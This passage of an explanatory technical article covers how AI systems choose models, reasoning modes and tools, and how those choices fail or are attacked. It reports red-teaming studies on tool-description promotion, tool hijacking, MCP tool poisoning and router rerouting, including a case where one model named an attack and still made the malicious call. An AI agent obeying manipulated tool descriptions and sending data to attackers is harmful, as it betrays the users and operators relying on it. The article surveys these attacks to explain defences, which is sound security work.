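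The window is probably a minor cause, though. Half of the queries had at most 86 tokens, and only 11.7% would have overflowed the window without shortening. The researchers also trained a router that accepts about 8,000 tokens, and it answered 78.4% of queries correctly, almost the same share as Switchcraft. Queries with 11 to 50 tools make up 28% of the test set, so a large improvement on them should have raised the overall score. Most of those queries come from one dataset of difficult multi-turn tasks, which may explain their higher error rate better than the window does.

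The window matters more in long conversations. In 2.5% of queries, the earlier turns alone would have filled it and pushed out the user's latest message. Switchcraft always adds the latest message first, and on these queries it was 4.2 points more accurate than a version that cut off the end of the text.

### What the thresholds change

A higher reliability threshold sends more queries to expensive models. These are Switchcraft's results at four settings, all with the same abstention threshold:

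| Reliability threshold | Correct answers | Model costs per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 75.0% | $1,260 |
| 0.80 | 76.7% | $1,980 |
| 0.90 | 78.3% | $2,750 |
| 1.00 | 79.7% | $4,360 |

In the last row, no model reaches the threshold, so the router always picks the one most likely to be right, whatever it costs. Each extra point of accuracy costs more than the one before it. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 costs about $420 per point of accuracy for a million queries, and raising it from 0.90 to 1.00 costs about $1,090.

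Thresholds work as intended only if the probabilities are accurate. When Agarwal and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to the classifier's uncorrected scores, accuracy fell to 73.3%, below that of GPT-5.3-chat alone. The probabilities can also become unreliable on new kinds of requests. On a benchmark kept out of training, Switchcraft still chose models well, but it abstained on only 2.8% of the queries that every model failed, compared with 56.9% on the original test set. A shop using a ready-made router would therefore need to check the thresholds on its own customers' messages. Attackers may also word messages to push a router towards the wrong model.

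### Reasoning too little or too much

With eight models, a wrong choice can be too cheap, too expensive or unsuited to the request. The trade-off is easier to see with a gate that has only two options. Many current models can either answer directly or first write a long chain of reasoning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, trained open models to make this choice themselves. The gate is therefore part of the answering model, but it uses a threshold as a separate router does.

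The model makes the choice with a single token, right after the marker that opens its reasoning. One line break starts the long reasoning, and a double line break skips it. If *p*_short is the probability of the double line break, the rule is:

skip the reasoning if *p*_short ≥ *τ*, otherwise reason at length

A model that skips the reasoning a question needs will get the answer wrong. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a model without reasoning gave the number of arrangements of the letters in MISSISSIPPI as 11!, which ignores the repeated letters. With reasoning, it gave the correct answer, 34,650. Unnecessary reasoning usually only wastes computation, as when a model reasons at length about 3*x* + 7 = 22, which it could have solved directly. Occasionally, though, long reasoning leads a model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have been right.

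The size of each loss depends on the question. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, Qwen3-8B scored 96.6% with reasoning and 84.1% without, and reasoning used about four times as many tokens. On harder problems from the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, it scored 74.4% with reasoning and 25.4% without.

A developer can set the threshold by comparing the two costs. Suppose that a lost answer costs *L* and unneeded reasoning costs *W*, and that long reasoning would get the question right. If *p* is the probability that a direct answer would also be right, skipping the reasoning is worthwhile when the expected loss is smaller than the saving:

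(1 − *p*)*L* < *W*, or *p* > 1 − *W*/*L*

If a wrong answer costs the shop $2 and the reasoning costs 10 cents, the threshold should be 0.95. This calculation requires *p*_short to be well calibrated. Kim and colleagues found only a weak relationship between *p*_short and correctness, so developers have to try several thresholds and measure the results.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B after training, averaged over MATH500 and two years of AIME problems:

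| Threshold | Questions given long reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 0% | 42.6% |
| 0.60 | 38.1% | 60.8% |
| 0.70 | 44.8% | 62.0% |
| 0.80 | 52.3% | 62.5% |
| 0.90 | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Always reason | 100% | 77.3% |

Raising the threshold recovers some lost answers but uses more computation. Even at 0.90, the model scores 14 points lower than when it always reasons, so the gate still skips reasoning on many questions that need it.

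On the hardest problems, the gate hardly seems to distinguish the questions that need long reasoning from the rest. On the 2024 AIME, it chose long reasoning 56.4% of the time and scored 52.9%. Based on the model's scores in each mode before training, using long reasoning on a random 56.4% of the questions would have scored about 53%. The gate did better on MATH500, scoring 90.5% where a random choice would have scored about 87%.

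Kim and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, but their figures don't show how often the gate itself was at fault. At a threshold of 0.75 on MATH500, they report four errors from reasoning too little and 77 from reasoning too much, and conclude that the gate errs on the side of caution. These are simply the numbers of wrong answers the model gave in each mode, so the 77 supposedly wasteful cases are lost answers too. None of the errors is classed as a question the model would fail in either mode, although the paper gives an example of one from the same model and dataset.

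At a threshold of 0.75, that model skipped reasoning on 62 of the 500 questions and scored 83.8% overall, about the same as when it always reasoned (83.6%). This cautious threshold therefore saved a little computation without measurably reducing accuracy. At 0.70, the model skipped reasoning on 93 more questions and got eight fewer right in total.

### The GPT-5 router

The best-known router failure happened on the day OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a "single auto-switching system" that replaced the choice between several models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, the router assigned each prompt to one of four variants (regular, mini, nano or pro), with an optional thinking mode for harder tasks.

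GPT-5's switch between models stopped working for part of the launch day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). He also said OpenAI was adjusting the router's decision boundary so that users would get the right model more often. The answers were probably poor because questions that needed reasoning went to a faster model, which is the more harmful of the two errors.

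Users saw the weaker answers but had no clear indication of which model had written them, so they could not tell a broken router from a bad model. Paying subscribers could bypass the router by selecting GPT-5 Thinking by hand. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering and to let Plus subscribers keep using the older GPT-4o. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that users were unhappy with the router more generally. OpenAI soon added a choice of Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

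In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing the router on sensitive and emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch to another model during such conversations. It decided separately for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to handle signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did, and began sending messages with those signs to GPT-5 Instant instead.

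Since then, OpenAI has mostly moved the choice of model from the router to the user. On 11 December 2025 it stopped automatically switching users on the free and cheap Go plans to reasoning and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported that this affected hundreds of millions of users. Their hard questions would now stay with the fast model unless they asked for reasoning themselves.

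Paying users kept automatic switching, but OpenAI moved it into a configuration menu in March 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Since June, Plus and Pro subscribers have chosen a level such as Instant, Medium or High, and a setting controls whether Instant may switch to Medium when a question needs more reasoning. In August, OpenAI announced a Think button for free and Go users. When GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT in October, the model depended on the user's plan, with GPT-6 Sol for most paid plans and the smaller GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users.

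A system may also switch models because the user has reached a usage limit, regardless of the request. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini as a fallback for users who had reached their limit, and they could not select it from the model list. The same question could get a weaker answer later in the day because the user had sent too many messages, and a developer could not find that cause from the question's wording alone.

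### Adapters and output heads

A company that needs several specialists can train adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how one shared model behaves, instead of running several complete models. In the common LoRA method, the adapted layer uses the weights *W* + *BA*, where *W* is the original matrix and *B* and *A* are two much smaller matrices trained for the specialist task. The shop could have one adapter for billing and another for returns, and load the one each request needs.

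The simplest way to assign a request is for the calling program to name the adapter. A shop's program might send everything typed into the returns form to the returns adapter, even a complaint about a double charge. A classifier can instead choose an adapter based on the request's text, or a search system can choose by comparing the request with examples of each adapter's work. Some systems blend several adapters with different weights, so there is no single choice to mark as right or wrong.

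An output head is a final layer that turns a network's internal numbers into a particular kind of result. For example, one network might have a head that sorts customers' messages by topic and another that estimates how urgent they are. The calling program usually selects the head, because the head determines what kind of result comes back. When a classifier selects the head instead, a wrong choice can produce a valid-looking result for a different task, such as an urgency score when the program needed a topic.

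Switchcraft's 13.6% is not a good estimate of how often these systems misroute, because its eight models come from three families, whereas adapters share almost all their weights and may succeed or fail on many of the same requests. A developer can measure the rate by running each test request through every adapter, as Agarwal and colleagues did with whole models.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models also contain routers of their own. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router in each of those layers picks a few for every token. This saves computation because the model uses only a fraction of its weights at a time. If *x* is the token's internal state, *E_i*(*x*) the output of expert *i* and *g_i*(*x*) the weight the router gives it, the layer computes

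*y* = Σ *g_i*(*x*) *E_i*(*x*), summed over the chosen experts

Suppose "I was charged twice" has five tokens, and the model has 30 such layers that each choose two experts per token. The model then selects an expert 300 times to read the message, and makes more selections for every word of its reply. None of these selections assigns the message to a billing expert. Developers train the experts and their routers together to predict text, without giving the experts subjects beforehand. They often also train the routers to spread tokens evenly across experts, so a token's assignment can depend partly on keeping the load balanced.

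A tester has no gold label for which experts should process a token. The tester can force a token through other experts and see whether the output changes, but many combinations may lead to the same answer, and a combination that helps one token may do nothing for the next. If the model calls the refund tool when it should have delegated to billing, the tester should record that substitution as the error, regardless of which experts were involved.

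## Misrouting caused on purpose

A model chooses between tools by their names, descriptions and arguments. A tool's provider usually writes all three, so it can change how often models choose the tool without changing what the tool does. This matters mainly when the shop connects outside tools, such as a coupon service from a public registry, because its own developers no longer write every description.

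Outside providers can misuse this influence through *promotion*, where a working tool attracts more calls than it merits, or *hijacking*, where a malicious tool draws requests meant for another. Extra calls alone are not evidence of either, because a well-written, honest description can also attract them. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that better descriptions raised a server's chance of selection by up to 260% against equivalent competitors.

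### Promotion

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took requests from the BFCL benchmark that needed one tool and offered models two copies of it, one with an edited description. They ran each request with the tools in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first one. The most effective single edit added assertive claims about the tool's quality and priority, and led GPT-4.1 to use the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 to 1 for both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, but across ten models it was only about 3 to 1. Some edits worked on one model but not another. For example, mentioning famous companies or people increased GPT-4.1's use of the edited copy but made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B's.

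Neither copy was a wrong choice in those tests. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, also tested whether ordinary sales language can lead a model to a tool that can't do the job. In the main experiments, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini had to call one of two tools. Combining four kinds of praise, none with a checkable claim, raised how often the models picked the praised tool by 44 and 43 percentage points. On applications Wang held back until the end, the gains were 35 and 31 points. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped a tool about as much as a single superlative.

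Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, praising that tool raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. Errors were most common when the model had to convert units or notice a small shortfall. Both models are small, and Wang separated numerical limits from region and language limits only after seeing the data. An exploratory test of five models found the same general preference for sales language, but its strength varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the tool with more sales text in 68% of trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 95%.

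Wang also calculated why providers would keep adding praise. Suppose two equal tools compete and praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by *κ*. A provider that adds praise alone gets *κ*/(*κ* + 1) of the calls instead of half. Measured against that half, the gain is

(*κ* − 1)/(*κ* + 1)

For nano, *κ* was about 23, so a provider gains by praising its own tool unless doing so costs more than 92% of what its fair share of traffic is worth. The gain is just as large if the competitor already praises its own tool. Once both do so, each gets half the traffic again, but both have paid for the advertising.

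Advertising already gives a small share of providers a financial reason to attract calls. In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues) examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). On the 226 servers that returned ads in their results, only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labelled as sponsored. The study did not measure whether these providers also wrote their descriptions to attract calls.

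### Hijacking

A malicious tool in a large library must be shortlisted before a model can choose it. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) introduced ToolHijacker, which targets both the shortlisting and the final choice, and tested it on eight language models and four retrievers. On the MetaTool benchmark, the malicious tool was always shortlisted, and GPT-4o chose it 96.43% of the time, although the attackers had tuned its description on a different model. Two defences that train models to resist injected instructions failed to stop the attack.

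Newer models resist some attacks of this kind, but not all. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebMCP, a protocol that lets websites offer tools to visiting agents. They assumed that the attacker controlled a third-party script on the site. When the attacker replaced a legitimate tool with a malicious one under the same name, the agents called it and sent it task data in 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the version of the attack. When the attacker instead used a separate malicious tool with a persuasive description, the attack succeeded in 59% of runs in one version and 36% in another. The second version never worked on Claude but worked on Gemini in 72% of runs.

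A better model is unlikely to help against a replacement under the same name, because the model already picks the correct name. An evaluation whose gold labels record only names would count the choice as correct. Persuasive descriptions are harder for the user to notice, because agents completed the original task in 81% to 85% of those runs, compared with 17% or 18% after a replacement.

A malicious description can also make an agent misuse a legitimate tool. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 set-ups, most of them popular frameworks for building agents. An attack counted as successful if the agent tried to send data to the attacker or opened a planted secret. Overall, 22.9% succeeded, and about half of the successes involved a call to one of the attacker's own tools.

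The success rate depended most on the model. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% against GPT-5.5 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. The attacks came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar ones in training, and their low rates may not hold for new attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack in words in four of its ten failures, but made the call anyway.

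Attackers can influence an agent's choice of skill without explicit commands. In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the wording of a skill to the wording of prompts that users might copy from a public prompt market. Neither text told the agent which skill to use. Across eight models, this raised the share of requests that went to the targeted skill from 15.2% to 63.5%. In a direct comparison, the disguised version reached 73.5% and an overt one 83.3%. The attack works only if the user has installed the skill and also reuses the attacker's prompt, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it would succeed in practice.

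Confirmed malicious skills are rare in public registries. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from a snapshot of 98,380 skills and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 were malicious, or about one in 600. One actor, who impersonated known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity. The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

### Attacks on routers

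A router that chooses between models reads the user's message, so an attacker can influence it without publishing a tool. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) generated short pieces of text that made routers send a query to the stronger, more expensive model. The same text worked on any query and did not lower the quality of the answers, so users would have no reason to complain, but the operator would pay more. In the Switchcraft test, GPT-5.3-chat cost about 23 times as much per query as GPT-5-nano.

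*RerouteGuard* (2026) reports an average success rate above 80% for three such attacks on four routers. The added text often worked by making a query look more complex, the property these routers measure. A filter for improbable wording is not an effective defence, because Shafran and colleagues could make the added text look ordinary. The guard proposed in *RerouteGuard* is trained to distinguish such additions from real complexity. It detected the attacks with 100% accuracy and flagged fewer than 4% of normal queries. The shop could send flagged messages to the cheap model instead of refusing them, so that a false alarm would do a customer little harm.

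Attackers can manipulate routers that shortlist tools through the tools' descriptions. In a small test in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), a language model acting as router shortlisted a malicious tool in all 39 tasks when the description openly told it to select the tool, but never did so with either of two milder descriptions. A router trained to score tools still shortlisted the tool with the overt description in 62% of tasks. *Beyond Plain MCP* therefore warns against treating a place on the shortlist as permission to use a tool.

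### Untrusted files and weaker subagents

The choice of subagent can also make an attack succeed, even if the attacker has no influence on that choice. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested what happens when a strong orchestrator has a cheaper model read untrusted files. They wrote questions about 180 fictional facts, stored a genuine record of each fact among other files, and added forged records that contradicted the genuine ones. The forgeries had two warning signs: they were older than the records they claimed to correct, and they lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

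In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker subagent Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra. These are the wrong answers out of 180:

| Harness and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker subagent reads them | Equally strong subagent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one forged note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged files | 1 | 75 | 0 |
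| Codex, one forged note | 0 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation alone did not cause the errors. Delegating to an equally strong subagent caused almost none, and delegating to the weaker model caused none when the files contained no forgery.

This happened partly because the summaries left out warning signs. With five forged files, Opus 5 pointed out the missing reference in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 summaries mentioned it. Opus then answered wrongly in 54 of the 84 runs without the warning (64%) and in 21 of the 96 runs with it (22%). With one forged note, only 55 summaries included the warning, but the error rates with and without it did not differ significantly. Wang and Mannby suggest that orchestrators also check less when they delegate. Opus used about half as many rounds of tool calls when it delegated, but the experiment can't show whether that caused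 the errors.

The paper's title overstates the result. With five forged files, Haiku alone was wrong on 136 facts, so the combined system did much better than its weakest member. The table also covers only forgeries that the orchestrator nearly always caught by itself. Against another type of forgery, GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong on 172 of 180 facts without delegating. Because Wang and Mannby made the orchestrators delegate, the results don't show how often orchestrators would delegate on their own.

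In a smaller test with 40 facts, requiring a quotation from the original record cut the wrong answers from 15 to 3, and a warning that the files might be unreliable cut them to 1. The shop could use the same warning whenever a subagent reads attachments from customers, and avoid giving that job to its cheapest model.

### Vetting tools

Vetting, the inspection of a tool before agents can use it, catches overt manipulation much more reliably than disguised manipulation. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) reports that existing detectors identify openly manipulative descriptions with 100% accuracy. In the skill-selection test by Wang and colleagues, human reviewers blocked the overt version in 91.4% of judgements but the disguised version in only 2.9%. Five language models acting as inspectors let the disguised version through 82.9% of the time.

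The main drawback of filtering is false alarms. In the same test, two ready-made filters for injected instructions wrongly blocked 26.5% and 37.5% of normal inputs, and the attacker's skill still received nearly half of the requests. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simpler scanner that looks for suspicious phrasing, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks but also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them because they referred to a related tool. Such references often help a model tell similar tools apart. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) adds that a description can influence how an agent uses another tool without mentioning that tool, so a scanner that looks for references will also miss some attacks.

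It's also unclear who should vet connected servers. Shaikh and Montaruli reported weaknesses to four organisations that maintain agent software, and all four rejected the reports. Microsoft, for example, replied that its documentation treats connected servers as trusted. In practice, the developer who connects a server has to inspect it.

### Signatures and allowlists

*ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers sign each version of a tool's definition, so that the harness can check who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it since. This would stop an attacker from altering an approved description unnoticed, and would make it harder to impersonate a known brand. It would not stop a provider from signing a description that contains exaggerated praise for its own tool. Providers also have to manage signing keys, and somebody has to review each new version.

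A harness can also refuse to accept two tools with the same name. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, does this. Attacks on it succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 23% to 26% in nine of the other set-ups. The rule also blocks legitimate tools that share a name. Li and colleagues collected public metadata for 367,174 tools, and 169 of them were named `send_email`.

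A fixed allowlist limits the agent to tools that the developer has approved. It keeps out unknown tools, however persuasive their descriptions, but it can't protect against an approved tool that later changes unless the harness also checks signatures or stored copies of the definitions. A short list can also limit the damage from other attacks. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, attacks using malicious text in tool results succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs with the full list of tools and in none when the agent saw only two or three, mostly because the tools the attacker wanted were no longer available. The drawback of an allowlist is that the agent can't use a suitable tool that nobody has approved yet.

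### Neutral descriptions

A registry or harness can rewrite a tool's description in neutral language instead of rejecting the tool. *ToolTweak* (2025) found that paraphrasing reduced the effect of manipulated descriptions for every model tested, but did not remove it. Wang got a larger improvement by presenting capabilities and limits as separate fields without sales text. On tasks that exceeded the praised tool's limit, this raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Warning the model about commercial partners was much less effective and clearly changed the choices of only one model in five.

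However, the fields have to be true. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a false safety marking alone led agents to call a malicious tool in 87% of runs on average. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) addresses this problem by generating descriptions from a tool's code. When an attacker tried to make the code sound more attractive, the tool's selection rate did not rise consistently. The method needs access to the code, which a provider may not share if the tool runs on the provider's server.

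Rewriting tool descriptions in neutral language also leaves the arguments unchanged. Li and colleagues found that differences in the arguments had the largest clear effect on selection in 19 of 30 combinations of task and model, more often than names or descriptions did. A harness could show the model standard argument names and translate them for each tool, but this would take a lot of work. The 169 `send_email` tools, for example, used 78 different sets of arguments. Rewriting descriptions can also remove useful facts, including the differences between similar tools.

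### Checking which description influenced a call

MindGuard, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, checks a call after the model has written it but before the harness runs it. Like Chen's experiments on short lists, it uses attention. For each part of the prompt, it squares the attention weights between that part and the call and adds them up, after removing tokens that attract attention whatever their content. If *w* is this total, the score for each tool that the model did not call is

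score = *w*(uncalled tool) / (*w*(user's request) + *w*(called tool))

A high score means the description of a tool the agent didn't call had an unusually strong influence. Suppose a customer asks about a coupon and the agent writes a refund call. If *w* is 0.6 for the coupon service, 0.3 for the customer's message and 0.2 for the refund tool, the coupon service scores 0.6/(0.3 + 0.2), or 1.2. With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would flag the call and name the coupon service as the source. It calculates separate scores for the choice of tool and for the arguments.

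At that threshold, MindGuard caught 91.2% of 68 manipulated calls by Qwen3-8B. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the normal calls the model made with a malicious description in its prompt, and none of those it made without one. A threshold of 0.5 caught 97.1%, but the false alarm rates rose to 13.1% and 1.5%, respectively. Across all the models tested, MindGuard identified the right source for at least 95% of the attacks it detected. The check added less than a second and no tokens per call.

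MindGuard does not cover promotion, or hijacking in which the agent calls the malicious tool itself. In both cases the manipulated description belongs to the called tool, so its influence lowers the scores. The researchers left out direct calls to malicious tools because they expected ordinary permission checks to block them. They tested only small open models, and did not test attackers who try to keep the attention on their descriptions low. The check also needs the model's attention weights, so anyone using a closed model would depend on its provider to run the check.

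## Detecting a wrong choice before it takes effect

MindGuard checks whether a manipulated description influenced the model's choice, but a model can also choose wrongly without an attacker. The harness can check for these mistakes at the same point, for example after the shop's agent writes a refund call for "I was charged twice" and before any money moves.

### Format checks

The simplest detector checks the call against the tool's schema and rejects it if the tool doesn't exist, a required argument is missing or a value has the wrong type. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes this as the one part of tool use where verification is comparatively mature. But a refund call with a valid order number and amount passes this check even if the customer shouldn't get a refund. *RubricRefine* (2026) points out that a wrong tool normally runs to completion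 without raising an error, so the harness may get no warning afterwards either.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested such checks on 500 wrong tool calls. A check for the right fields accepted 437 of them. Adding a check of the tool's name reduced that to 374, and also checking the argument values reduced it to 187. Only an exact comparison with the correct call caught all 500, but a live system has no correct call to compare with. The shop could add its own rules, such as blocking refunds on orders the agent hasn't looked up, but these would catch only the mistakes somebody had thought of.

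### The model's own probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every token it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole call, and the negative logarithm turns that into an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = −Σ log *p*(token, given everything before it)

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested this score on BFCL with eight open models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC reached 0.76 on the four types of item that need a call, and 0.78 when they added calls that the models made when no function fitted.

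Those figures count any error in the call, including wrong arguments. Wu and colleagues tested detection of wrong tools alone, on four small models. Using the probability of the tool name the model wrote gave an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67. Comparing the probabilities of all the candidate names worked better on three models (0.76 to 0.88) but was barely better than chance on Qwen3 4B (0.54). These figures are imprecise because the models made few such errors, but they suggest that an AUROC for whole calls is a poor guide to how well a detector catches substitution.

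On BFCL's "parallel multiple" items, Ye and colleagues held back the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty, using a version of the score that ignores tokens fixed by the syntax. Accuracy was 79% across all calls and 86% across those that remained. Out of 1,000 calls, this would hold back about 112 wrong calls and 188 right ones, and let 98 wrong calls through. Developers often can't use the method on leading closed models because these tend not to disclose token probabilities.

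### Whether the confidence is calibrated

A confidence score is calibrated if calls scored at 90% turn out right 90% of the time. Calibration is different from ranking. If a model is right half the time and every call gets a score of 50%, the scores are perfectly calibrated but can't separate right calls from wrong ones. The usual measure sorts calls into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

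calibration error = Σ (share of calls in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Ye and colleagues used a smoothed version of this measure and found an error of 0.147, or roughly 15 percentage points, for the probability of the whole call. That probability was mostly too low, because multiplying many probabilities gives a small number. Ignoring the tokens fixed by the syntax cut the error to 0.091, and using only the least likely of the remaining tokens cut it to 0.053. The average token probability was far too high, at 0.97 for models that got fewer than 90% of calls right. A developer with enough labelled calls can correct all of these scores, but the correction doesn't change how each score ranks the calls, so it doesn't make the detector better at separating right calls from wrong ones.

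The closest evidence for leading models is about their stated confidence in answers to questions, which may differ from their confidence in a choice of tool. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98% on its highest-confidence answers, but about 82% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material. Stated confidence seems to be less reliable partway through a long task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) collected a stated confidence with each tool call. Halfway through the runs, this confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

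Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that even perfectly calibrated confidence at each step isn't enough to determine the chance that a whole run succeeds. Suppose an agent makes two choices per run, and each is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, both choices are right in 81% of runs. If the errors always occur in the same runs, the figure is 90%, and if they never do, it is 80%. The range is much wider in long runs. In the paper's tests on four models, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps the agent had taken.

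### Agreement across repeated samples

Another approach is to run the same request several times, with some randomness, and flag the request if the calls differ. This works on closed models, but it multiplies the cost and measures only how consistently the model makes the same choice. If a vague description leads the shop's agent to choose the refund tool by mistake, the agent may make the same mistake in all ten samples.

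Ye and colleagues found that models repeat the same mistake across samples often enough to cancel the benefit of sampling. Ten samples gave an AUROC of 0.74, even when the researchers treated calls that differed only in form as identical, compared with 0.78 for their best score from a single call. In one example, every sample from Qwen2.5-7B added an unwanted year to a request for a sculpture's value. Function calls leave the model few ways to vary its output, so its samples fell into 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 on ordinary factual questions.

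### A second model as checker

A second model can read the request, the list of tools and the proposed call, and judge whether they fit together. Using a separate model may help because models can be more overconfident in answers that appear to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of four mutually exclusive answers, which should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the answer appeared to come from the user, and from 198% to 315% when it appeared to be the model's own.

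*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six such judges against a program that knew the right calls. The judges ranged from a 20-billion-parameter open model to leading closed ones. On hard requests, without a reference answer, their agreement with the program was between 77% and 82%, whatever their size. This measure gives partial credit and also takes into account the arguments, the order of the calls and whether the calls cover the whole request, so it isn't the share of wrong tools that a judge would catch. Letting the judges reason first added at most 0.3 points. A detailed scoring guide added up to 6.5 points for one pair of judge and agent, but for another pair it added less overall and reduced agreement on hard requests.

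The checker may also lack the information it needs. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) gives its judges only the last few steps and the first 1,000 characters of each tool result, because deployed systems shorten the context in similar ways. If a long card record shows near the end that the second charge is only a hold, the judge's input omits this and the judge cannot detect that the refund is a mistake.

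A checker can also be biased towards acting. *ToolRM* (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 32 candidate outputs from Qwen3-1.7B. Compared with using the small model's single most likely output, this reduced substitution (wrong function names) from 62 cases to 39, but increased over-dispatch (calls made when no function fitted) from 185 to 210.

### Probes on internal activations

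A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activations. It adds almost no computation to a run but, like MindGuard, needs access to the model's internals. Wu and colleagues' version uses the tool vectors they built for steering. It can flag a request before the model writes anything, if the request's hidden state is almost equally close to two of those vectors. Its AUROC for detecting wrong tool choices was 0.76 to 0.78 on three models and 0.61 on Qwen3 4B.

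In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the last layer's activations at the function name, the arguments and the end of the call. The probe was meant to detect any mismatch with the reference call, so the results don't separate wrong tool choices from other mismatches.

| Model | Calls that were wrong | Wrong calls caught | Alarms that were real | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy if it never raised an alarm |
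|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 53% | 86% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 61% | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen-7B | 17% | 62% | 34% | 74% | 83% |

For Qwen-7B, the probe caught about 206 of 333 wrong calls and wrongly flagged about 400 right ones. A detector that accepted every call would have been more accurate, but it would have caught none of the wrong calls.

Healy and colleagues also report that their probe finds more errors than repeated sampling on every model, but that comparison uses the probe's average over right and wrong calls. On wrong calls alone, sampling three times caught more than the probe for GPT-OSS-20B (79%) and Llama (73%), and less for Qwen (45%). Nearly every call that sampling flagged was wrong. This comparison is rough, because the reported accuracies suggest that the share of errors wasn't always the same for both methods, but it gives little support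 to the claim that probes find more errors.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores, from tests on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Before the model wrote anything, probes detected needless calls (over-dispatch) with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 and missed calls (omission) with 0.90 to 1.00. A probe on the written call detected wrong arguments with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. The probes needed only one or two neurons (individual units inside a layer) for missed calls, 2 to 16 for needless calls and about 128 for wrong arguments.

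Random sets of neurons, matched for number and layer, detected the errors almost as well as the selected neurons, with a difference in AUROC of at most 0.011. The information is spread so widely that a probe can pick it up almost anywhere, although the paper's title could suggest that particular neurons are responsible for misuse.

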